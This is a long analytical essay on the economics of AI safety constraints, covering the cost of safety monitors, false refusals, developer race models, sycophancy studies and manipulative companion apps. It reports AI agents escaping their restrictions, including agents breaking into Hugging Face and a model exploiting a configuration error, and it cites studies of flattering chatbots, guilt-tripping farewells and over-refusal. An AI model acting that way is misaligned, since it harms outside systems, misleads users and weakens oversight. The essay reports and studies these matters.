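The computing a language model needs to process a token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so we can estimate how much computing a safety classifier adds by comparing its size with the assistant's. Lee and colleagues checked their training examples with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Running a classifier of that size on everything the assistant reads and writes would double the computing for an 8-billion-parameter assistant, add about 11% for a 70-billion-parameter one, and add about 1% for a 700-billion-parameter one.

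A real system could differ from this estimate in either direction. Computers process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text, which reduces the computing that monitoring requires. But many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a monitor's share of the total computing is larger than it would be if those models used all of them.

Developers can also give the monitor less to read. If four fifths of the text is a reasoning model's working, a monitor that reads only the rest adds about 2% instead of 11%. But Sun, Liu and colleagues point out that the working can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal. Developers can instead screen everything with a very small classifier and send only suspicious cases to the larger one. If the screen adds 1% and passes on 5% of the text, the total is about 1.6%, though the larger classifier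 can't catch anything the screen fails to pass on.

False refusals add to the alignment tax whether they come from the model or the monitor. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' results, even the improved version's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound suspicious was 18 percentage points higher than the original model's. If such prompts make up 1% of requests, the developer fails to serve an extra 0.2% or so of all requests. For a computer security company where they make up 30%, the figure is about 5%.

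### What these figures imply for c

To estimate c, the cost of the constraint, we also need to convert lost capability into a price. Demirer and colleagues found that a point on the Artificial Analysis index is worth 4% in price. If the same holds for a point on the benchmarks above, losing 1 point reduces fitness by 0.04 and losing 4 points reduces it by 0.16. This conversion is crude, partly because the tests differ.

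The table combines it with the monitoring and refusal estimates. The calculation assumes that a developer's growth falls in proportion to the drop in answers it can sell, and leaves out any customers the constraint attracts or penalties it helps the developer avoid.

| Case | Capability | Monitoring | False refusals | c | Generations from 90% to 50% if s = c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no capability loss, cheap monitor | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 219 |
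| Middle: 1 point lost, monitor reads only answers | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 36 |
| High: 4 points lost, monitor reads everything, many security customers | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |

For ordinary office work, c is probably between the low and middle cases, because many customers would not notice if an agent scored a point lower on a difficult science test. The high case could apply to a specialised market such as computer security. None of these estimates comes from a company's accounts, and the range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how much customers care about such losses.

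The laboratory results may overstate the tax for a large developer. Academic teams often train small models on about a thousand examples and can try only a few settings. A company can mix safety examples with ordinary work, compare many versions, and release only the best. Mixing alone helps somewhat. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by Sun, Liu and colleagues scored 93.1% on MATH500 when its training included ordinary reasoning problems and 90.6% when it did not. Researchers who propose a remedy also have a reason to compare it with a bad alternative, and no company would sell a model that had lost two thirds of its reasoning score.

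The results may also understate the alignment tax. They leave out what developers lose by releasing a model later. Most of these models still gave some harmful answers after training, and Cotton-Barratt's curves imply that meeting a stricter standard would increase the tax.

The tests also consist mostly of single questions, while customers increasingly want agents that carry out long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of refusing unnecessarily at each step, and one refusal ends the task, it would fail to finish about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. A false refusal rate that hardly matters for a chatbot could therefore make an agent unusable for long projects, unless it can ask a person for permission and carry on.

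## What delay costs, and models of a race between developers

Safety work can lose a developer customers even if it makes the model no less capable, because the work takes time. If testing delays a finished model by a month, buyers use competitors' models in the meantime. Comparing benchmark scores from before and after safety training would not show this loss, which falls under what Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax.

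A delay does far more damage if it recurs. A developer that loses a month in every generation is a year behind after twelve generations. Suppose a developer's computing grows by 50% each time it releases a model and stays level in between. Its rivals release a model every 26 weeks, and safety testing stretches its own cycle to 28. In 26 weeks it gets through 26/28 of a generation on average, so its computing grows by a factor of 1.5^(26/28), about 1.457, while its rivals' grows by 1.5. The selection coefficient s is 1 − 1.457/1.5, or about 0.03. If the delay happened only once, the developer's odds would fall by 3% and then stay level. If rivals released every 13 weeks, a recurring two-week delay would raise s to about 0.05.

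### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the activity to an internal research model that it had never planned to release.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though OpenAI did not quantify the cost. After the two weeks, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company held back its largest planned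 run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold after that date. Work on customer products continued.

A second delay had a different cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It slowed Astra's development, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of plans to delay the release. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September. OpenAI had not published a planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

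Anthropic also slowed down. It disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, its second such pause in three months by KQED's count. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters had reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably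 stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Converting weeks into capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. This gives a rough idea of how far the field advances while one developer waits.

| Delay | Length | Rise in the best score over that time |
|---|---|---|
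| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| OpenAI's first training pause | 2 weeks | just under 0.6 points |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run, if it began on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers | 5½ weeks | 1.5 to 1.6 points |
| A withheld release | each month | 1.2 points |

Epoch's scale differs from the Artificial Analysis scale, on which each additional point was associated with a 4% higher price, so we can't convert these figures directly into lost revenue.

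A two-week delay looks more serious when compared with the median time a leading model has kept its place, which is only about seven weeks. A rival's next release usually ends that lead, and the rival won't postpone it because the leader released late. A developer that releases two weeks late therefore loses two of its seven weeks in the lead, and one that releases seven weeks late may never lead. The loss of customers is probably smaller than this suggests, since most firms in the Azure data stayed mainly with one model. It is greatest among buyers who always want the best model.

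A two-week pause in training can delay a release by less than two weeks, because engineers can prepare data, test earlier versions or fix the next stage while the run is idle. Selection depends on differences between developers, so the overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses reduced the time either lost relative to the other, but both lost time relative to any developer that kept training.

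Monitoring may cause more delay in the long run than the pauses did, because its delay would recur with every generation of models. OpenAI now requires detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token during higher-risk training and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. It estimates that this requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, about double the highest estimate above for monitoring a large assistant's ordinary requests. If a training run's speed depends entirely on that computing and the developer can't get more, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks.

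### A model of the race

These figures assume that a developer two weeks behind loses roughly two weeks' worth of business. If the first developer to reach some goal takes most of the reward, a small delay could mean losing nearly everything. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race and finds when unsafe developers spread.

Two teams race to complete W rounds of development. In each round they share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe team works at speed 1 and pays a safety cost k, while an unsafe team works at a higher speed v and pays nothing. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that tie share it. But an unsafe team has a probability p of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. The table gives the payoffs in each round, excluding the prize and any losses from disaster.

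| Team | Rival | Payoff per round | With b = 4, k = 1, v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − k | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(1 + v) − k | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | vb/(1 + v) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 |

The model can also include a chance that someone catches an unsafe team, which then earns nothing that round. This chance is zero in the results below for long races. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more per round.

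In a short race, the prize is so large that the payoffs in the table hardly matter. Two safe teams can each expect half the prize after W rounds, which is B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams can expect the same half, but they finish v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p, so each averages (1 − p)vB/(2W). The teams are better off if both are safe when

p > 1 − 1/v.

To see which strategy spreads, consider a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe team shares the prize when it meets another safe team and wins nothing when it meets an unsafe one, so it averages B/(4W). An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half of it against an unsafe one, so it averages 3(1 − p)vB/(4W). Safety does better only when

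p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe teams are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is between them, every team would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe teams spread anyway. At a 60% risk, for example, an unsafe team averages 0.45B/W and a safe one 0.25B/W. If fitness were proportional to those payoffs, s would be 0.44, well above the highest value estimated earlier from capability losses, monitoring and refusals.

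More competitors make this worse, because a safe team is more likely to face at least one unsafe rival. With five teams, unsafe development spreads at any risk of disaster below 94%, while the risk above which the teams would all prefer safety stays at 33%.

The thresholds depend little on how much faster the unsafe team is, because in the model even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. If safety stretches a 26-week cycle to 28 weeks, v is only 1.08, but unsafe development still spreads, against the teams' joint interest, at any risk between 7% and 69%. Real projects run into unexpected problems, so a team expected to take two weeks longer would often finish first. The model therefore exaggerates the effect of short delays, though it may describe a lead of a year fairly well.

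### Why a long race differs

When the race is very long, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff per round, so the outcome depends on the payoffs in the table. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − p) each, so both teams do better by being safe when the risk p is above 50%. But in a population split evenly between always-safe and unsafe teams, the safe teams do better only when the risk is above about 64%.

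Han and colleagues also include a conditionally safe team, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. In a short race this hardly helps, because an unsafe rival gains its winning lead in the first round. In a long race, the conditional team loses a little to an unsafe rival in the first round and then matches it. Two conditional teams stay safe throughout. In their model, conditional safety does better than unsafe development once the risk of disaster is above 25%. But the teams would jointly earn more by being unsafe at any risk below 50%, so Han and colleagues conclude that governments might sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in long races.

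That conclusion seems shaky because Han and colleagues' payoffs include no risk of disaster for a conditional team that has switched to unsafe work, although it is then doing almost the same work as its rival. If we apply the same risk to both, the 25% threshold rises to 50%, and conditional teams spread only when safety is in the teams' joint interest. Han and colleagues also define social welfare as the teams' average payoff. They consider disasters that harm other teams in the race, but not harm to the public. Counting that harm could make safe development worthwhile at a much lower risk of disaster.

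Commercial AI looks more like the long race. Companies earn revenue continually, and the leader changes every couple of months. But some developers expect the first system that can automate AI research to give its owner a lasting advantage. A company that believes this has the incentives of a short race, whether or not the belief is true.

### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other player's company. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development, with the payoffs in the table above. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and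 then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, so this was a short race in Han and colleagues' sense.

Winners could lose all their earnings from the race if they had chosen unsafe development. A winner who had always chosen it faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of this, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. Losers kept their smaller earnings whatever they had chosen.

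After the first round, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer with the 90% maximum. In a group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. By contrast, an evolutionary model of the same game, at its main settings, predicts unsafe choices about 98% of the time with a 60% maximum and 2% with a 90% maximum. To match the players' choices, the researchers had to assume that people hardly favour the more profitable strategy when they copy one another.

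The clearest pattern was that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. The researchers found this after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it may not show cause and effect, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the same analysis excluded players' first choices. When players had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead were more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that combined all the situations found no clear effect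 of position.

The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to take risks. A player who was certain to lose earned 1.4 points more per round from unsafe development and could not suffer the setback. A real developer in second place can still cause a disaster and might face the consequences.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human players' 56%. Players with similar averages could still behave differently. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people's choices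 changed little.

A player's position in the race had no consistent effect on how often it chose unsafe development. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. Part of this reversal may occur because a model that often makes unsafe choices moves faster and so tends to be in the lead.

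The prompt mattered far more than the agent's place in the race. Pham and colleagues tested seven models, including some outside the original group, with a range of descriptions of the executive. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the companies' instructions may also matter more than the agents' place in the race.

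These models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. The results are poor evidence of how developers would behave, though they show that a simulated race can have almost any outcome depending on the model and the prompt.

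### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers account for their rivals in their safety policies. Anthropic pledged in its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead publishes roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

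Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The short race supports this argument. A safe team that faces an unsafe rival doesn't prevent the disaster by holding back, and it wins nothing, so it has no resources for the next race. If Anthropic stopped, it would also lose its influence on regulation and its ability to study the most capable models.

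The objection is that the exception applies when pausing would set a developer back most, which is when a promise to pause matters most. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. If the leading model usually keeps its place for about seven weeks, few developers will have a large enough lead to pause for long without losing it. Two evenly matched companies with this policy would both continue development even if both would rather stop.

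The new policy also differs from conditional safety in Han and colleagues' model. A conditional team drops safety only after its rival does, which gives the rival a reason to stay safe. An exception based on a developer's lead can apply even when its rivals are being careful, so it doesn't reward them for their restraint. A developer could keep more of the deterrent by tying the exception to what rivals do, for instance by dropping a safeguard only after a competitor releases a comparable model without it. The developer would need a way to check what competitors are doing, but outsiders can rarely see how a company trains its models.

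Companies continued to pause voluntarily after February. Anthropic paused some of its training that summer without the old pledge in force, and OpenAI paused twice. OpenAI said its first pause carried out a commitment to slow or stop when it could not make its systems safe enough. But the pauses whose length OpenAI disclosed lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. A company that stops for two weeks after its agents break into another firm might still refuse to stop for six months over a danger that has not yet appeared.

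## Constraints that protect the buyer and constraints that protect others

In the race models, safety only slows a developer down, because the models include no customers who might prefer a safer product. Real customers do prefer one when the constraint protects them. Suppose an AI agent does office tasks for $1 each, and in one task out of a thousand it deletes files that cost the customer $50 to replace, an average loss of 5 cents per task. A customer who knows this will pay up to 5 cents more per task for an agent that never deletes files without asking. If the constraint costs the developer 3 cents per task, the developer can raise the price by 4 cents, and each side gains a cent.

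Now suppose the agent leaves the customer's files alone, but in one task out of a thousand it does $50 of damage to a stranger's server. A constraint that prevents this also costs 3 cents per task and saves 5 cents on average, but the savings go to the stranger, so the customer prefers the agent that is 3 cents cheaper. The constrained developer has to absorb the cost or lose sales, so its selection coefficient s is positive. A customer would pay the 3 cents only if a stranger's loss mattered to them at least 60% as much as their own.

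The sign of s changes if the customer or the developer has to pay enough for the damage, for instance through liability. A charge of 3 cents per task would make the two agents equally attractive, and a higher charge would favour the constrained agent.

Cars offer a precedent for both kinds of constraint. Airbags protect the people in the car, so manufacturers can advertise them to buyers, while exhaust controls mainly protect people outside. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold almost half a million diesel cars with software that ran the full emissions controls only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and their owners had little reason to notice. The contrast isn't perfect, since US law eventually required airbags too.

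### Who benefits from each constraint

| Constraint | Benefit to the buyer | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|
| Not deleting a customer's files | Nearly all of it | Little |
| Keeping customer data private | Trade secrets stay secret | Protects patients, clients and employees named in the data |
| Staying within authorised scope | No unwanted purchases or changes | Protects outside systems the agent might enter |
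| Refusing help with weapons | Almost none | Protects potential victims |
| Not attacking outside systems | Less risk of blame or retaliation | Protects the systems' owners and users |

Privacy constraints can protect both the buyer and third parties, because a buyer's files often describe other people. A hospital benefits when an agent keeps its contracts secret, but if the agent leaks medical records, the patients have more to lose than the hospital.

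Staying within authorised scope can protect both the customer and others, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can hurt anyone. It might delete the wrong folder on the customer's computer or break into another company, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. Customers who pay to prevent the wrong deletion may therefore also buy outsiders some protection. But if a customer tells the agent to attack a competitor, this constraint gives it no reason to refuse.

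Refusing to help with weapons comes closest to being a constraint that protects only third parties. An honest customer never asks for such help, so they notice the constraint only when the agent occasionally refuses a harmless request by mistake.

### Two constraints in one training run

Suppose each cent in the examples above changes an agent's fitness by 0.01. The constraints on deleting files and on damaging servers then each reduce fitness by 0.03. Customer demand for the first adds 0.05, but customers place no value on the second. A developer might install the constraints separately, for a total reduction of 0.06, or together in one training run, for a reduction of perhaps 0.04.

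Training can plausibly teach a model both kinds of constraint at once. For example, Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data reduced harmful choices even on topics the documents did not cover.

| Product | Cost | Value to customers | s against an unconstrained rival | s against a rival that protects only files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects only files | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |
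| Protects only servers | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Protects both, trained separately | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Protects both, trained together | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

When one training run installs both constraints, the agent gains ground on an unconstrained rival, and strangers are protected without paying for it. But the agent loses ground to a rival that protects only the customer's files. The protection for strangers therefore lasts only while it is hard to separate from the protection customers want. In this example, removing the protection for strangers gives a rival an advantage of 0.01 per generation, so a rival will remove it only if the disadvantage from doing so is smaller than that.

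Huang and colleagues took about 15 minutes to teach a model to refuse. A developer may be able to remove refusals just as quickly, in which case bundling the two kinds of constraint gives outsiders little lasting protection. A habit that a model learns throughout pretraining might be harder to remove without damaging the rest of its behaviour.

### The negative alignment tax

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* argues that limits on an AI system often make it more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2024, goes further and says researchers should aim for this, disputing the view that the best possible tax is zero. If alignment makes a system more capable, developers will adopt it even if they don't care about safety.

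The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes models less toxic. It also makes them much better assistants, which is probably why every leading developer uses it. The best case the essay imagines is a single technique that both eliminates the risk of human extinction and improves capability so much that no competitor can do without it.

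One commenter objected that human feedback makes models useful because raters reward helpful answers. The commenter expected that telling raters to ignore harmlessness would leave capability unchanged or improve it. The essay's reply was that refusals account for only a small part of what the training does. That is probably true, but it supports the objection, because a rival could drop the refusals and keep the rest of the training. The essay compares GPT-4 with the version before this training, but a competitor would sell a model trained only to be helpful.

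Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average and still leave a dangerous advanced system easier to build than a safe one. The person who replied agreed, and argued that the techniques worth looking for are those that by their nature improve safety and capability together.

The argument works well for reliability and obedience, which buyers want. Boudry and Friederich name docility, obedience and non-aggression as traits people might select for even in a ruthless market. Buyers have every reason to want an agent that is docile and obedient towards them and does not harm them, but whether it harms anyone else matters much less to their choice.

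### Protecting users from what they prefer

Some constraints protect users from behavior they like. The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. A limit on sycophancy protects the buyer because it benefits the user, but the user may still choose a product without that limit.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AI systems. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed them. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

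The other two systems averaged 22.7%. If computing power were divided in proportion to these choices, s for a system that doesn't flatter would be 1 − 22.7/54.6, or 0.58. That is far too high for a real market, because the conversations were short and nobody was choosing a product to pay for. But people did prefer the flattering system to both the neutral one and the challenging one, so the preference goes against the constraint.

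In a separate study, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three systems or to none for three weeks. Those with the flattering system reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but found their AI conversations more helpful. Customers are unlikely to switch because of a harm that is this small and appears outside the product.

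In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, so flattery can harm third parties as well as users.

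The 13% probably overstates what a developer would lose by limiting flattery. Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, and a balanced chatbot would presumably annoy fewer people. The figure also measures what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

Participants called the chatbot objective or fair about equally often whether or not it flattered them. This makes honesty hard for a developer to sell, because people who think they already have it won't pay extra. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report, in the version published in *Science*, that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Selection for flattery would produce a market of flattering models, but so would training on human ratings without any competition. Training on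 the ratings that make alignment profitable can therefore also make a model more flattering.

More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default model. When a simulated user pressed each version to change its answers, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

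About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and a similar number used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. A developer might therefore lose customers by making a model flatter less than the default, without gaining any by making it flatter more. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest gain.

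The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions either, so the writers saw no benefit that made up for the less pleasant conversation. The result might change where mistakes are expensive and someone else buys the assistant. An employer who buys one for its accountants, for example, pays for their errors but isn't the person being flattered.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

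Manipulation can increase usage even when people dislike it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with an AI character. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 farewells, and the apps answered 37% of them with tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Someone who has said goodbye normally writes little more, so even a 14-fold increase may amount to only a few messages. In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12 to 23% of conversations contained a farewell.

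The same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. So whether limiting manipulation helps or harms a developer depends partly on how long the developer waits before judging the results. In a hypothetical app, manipulative farewells might increase each user's activity by 5% but raise the share of users who leave each month from 10% to 11%.

| Period over which the developer counts usage | Manipulative app's total usage compared with an honest app's |
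|---|---|
| 3 months | 4% higher |
| 12 months | About the same |
| Until every user has left | 4.5% lower |

If revenue follows usage, the constraint has an s of about 0.04 over three months and about −0.05 over the users' whole time with the app. A developer that tests designs for three months would drop a constraint that would have earned it more in the long run.

Advertising makes this worse because it separates the buyer from the user. Three of the apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) showed advertisements, and advertisers pay for attention whether or not the user enjoys the extra minutes.

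### When buyers can't see what they are buying

Buyers reward a constraint only if they can tell which agents have it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which they can't. Firms supply machines with electricity, and each machine's software divides the machine's output between goods for people and new machines that run copies of the same software.

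The number h is how many new machines a machine builds before it starts making goods for people. In an efficient economy h is 1, so each machine replaces itself once and the rest of its output goes to people. A machine with h = 1.1 builds 10% more copies of itself and produces less for people.

If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for machines with h above 1. A firm that owned one would lose money by building more, so it would withhold the electricity, and these machines would not spread. If buyers can't read the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, so machines with h above 1 multiply. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

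The main result covers the case in between, where buyers see how many machines each machine built, plus a random error of at most a. An ordinary machine gives a reading between 1 − a and 1 + a. Suppose buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine with a reading above 1 + a. In each generation, a variant then multiplies by

h × (the probability that its reading is at most 1 + a).

Let a be 0.1, and suppose that errors become steadily rarer with size until they disappear at that limit. Buyers catch a variant with h = 1.05 in 12.5% of cases, so it multiplies by 0.92 and dies out. They catch one with h = 1.01 in only 0.5% of cases, so it multiplies by 1.005 and spreads. Making the variant smaller reduces its chance of detection faster than it reduces its advantage, so some variant can always spread. Ely and Szentes conclude that any error, however small, makes the efficient economy unstable.

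The theorem leaves out how long this takes. In the example, even the fastest variant grows by about 0.5% per generation. At that rate, it would need about 1,400 generations to go from 0.1% of machines to half. Measurements ten times as accurate would make its growth about a hundred times slower.

The result also depends on large errors being rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the h = 1.01 variant 5% of the time, and every variant with h above 1 would die out. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly with its size.

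Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) raised other objections to an earlier draft: rising costs would make it harder for machines powerful enough to change the world to keep multiplying, and people could offer better contracts instead of just destroying the variants they detect. The model also assumes that people can't change the software, whereas AI developers routinely retrain their models. The model is therefore weak evidence that a real economy would end in zero consumption. It is more useful for showing that a constraint that protects the buyer can become less common when buyers measure its benefits badly, especially if each departure from it is small.

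Transparency solves the problem in this model because people buy everything they value. It would not protect the stranger's server, because customers could know exactly how much damage an agent does and still buy it to save 3 cents.

People could also stop being the buyers. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents grow hops and barley, trade them to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. People buy nothing from the agents, so an agent that sends them beer gets nothing in return. An agent that sends them half its beer is half as likely to take over a vacant farm as one that produces the same amount and keeps it all. In Chassang's simulations with language models, agents that shared unconditionally soon lost out to more selfish ones.

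## How users and buyers respond to refusals and restrictions

Most customers notice a safety constraint only when a model refuses to do something they asked. L, the demand that a constrained agent loses, depends on how often this happens and, in large part, on what customers do next. They might rephrase the request, give up on it, or take all their work to another company.

### Votes against refusals

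Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt and pick the better of two AI models' answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 of these comparisons. It used a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers to separate ethical refusals, where a model declines on moral or safety grounds, from technical refusals, where it lacks the ability or the information to answer.

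| Type of answer | Contests won | Contests won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Even ordinary answers won well under half their contests because visitors can also declare a tie. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was plainly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the visitor's request. Pasch suggests that people resent ethical refusals more than technical ones because they feel judged.

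Voting on the site differs from buying a product, though. A visitor judges one answer, while a customer chooses a product for thousands of requests, nearly all of which it will answer. The visitor also sees the rival's answer next to the refusal and can easily reject the refusal, whereas a customer would have to open another product to find out whether it would have helped. And the person who pays may not be the person who typed the prompt. For example, an employer might be glad that an assistant refused an employee.

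Even if computing power followed these votes exactly, a model that seldom refuses would lose little. If it refuses 2% of prompts on ethical grounds, its average win rate falls by 2% of 28 points, from 36% to about 35.4%, which is a selection coefficient of about 0.016.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to model which AI systems people would choose when each might refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. A proprietary developer's average loss from refusals may therefore be small even if it loses heavily among the people who send such prompts.

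### The same prompt, refused and answered

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to study what people did after a refusal, measuring whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

Kireyev estimated that a refusal made users of the model Koala-13b 3 percentage points less likely to continue a conversation than an answer did. The unadjusted gap was 21 points, but that comparison is misleading because people who send risky prompts tend to continue less often even when the model answers.

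The adjustment works because language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. When chance determines whether the model refuses, any difference in what users do next should come from the refusal.

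Most prompts have no exact duplicate, so Kireyev also represented each one by 1,024 numbers that capture its meaning, plus a score for how risky OpenAI's moderation tool judged it. From these, one statistical model predicts e, the chance of a refusal. Another predicts m, the chance that the user would have continued if the AI had answered. Let Y be 1 if the user did continue and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of refused conversations. The estimated effect of a refusal is

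(1/n) × [sum over refused conversations of (Y − m) − sum over answered conversations of (Y − m) × e/(1 − e)].

The sum over refused conversations measures how far users fell short of the prediction. The sum over answered conversations corrects errors in the prediction, giving the most weight to prompts that the AI was likely to refuse.

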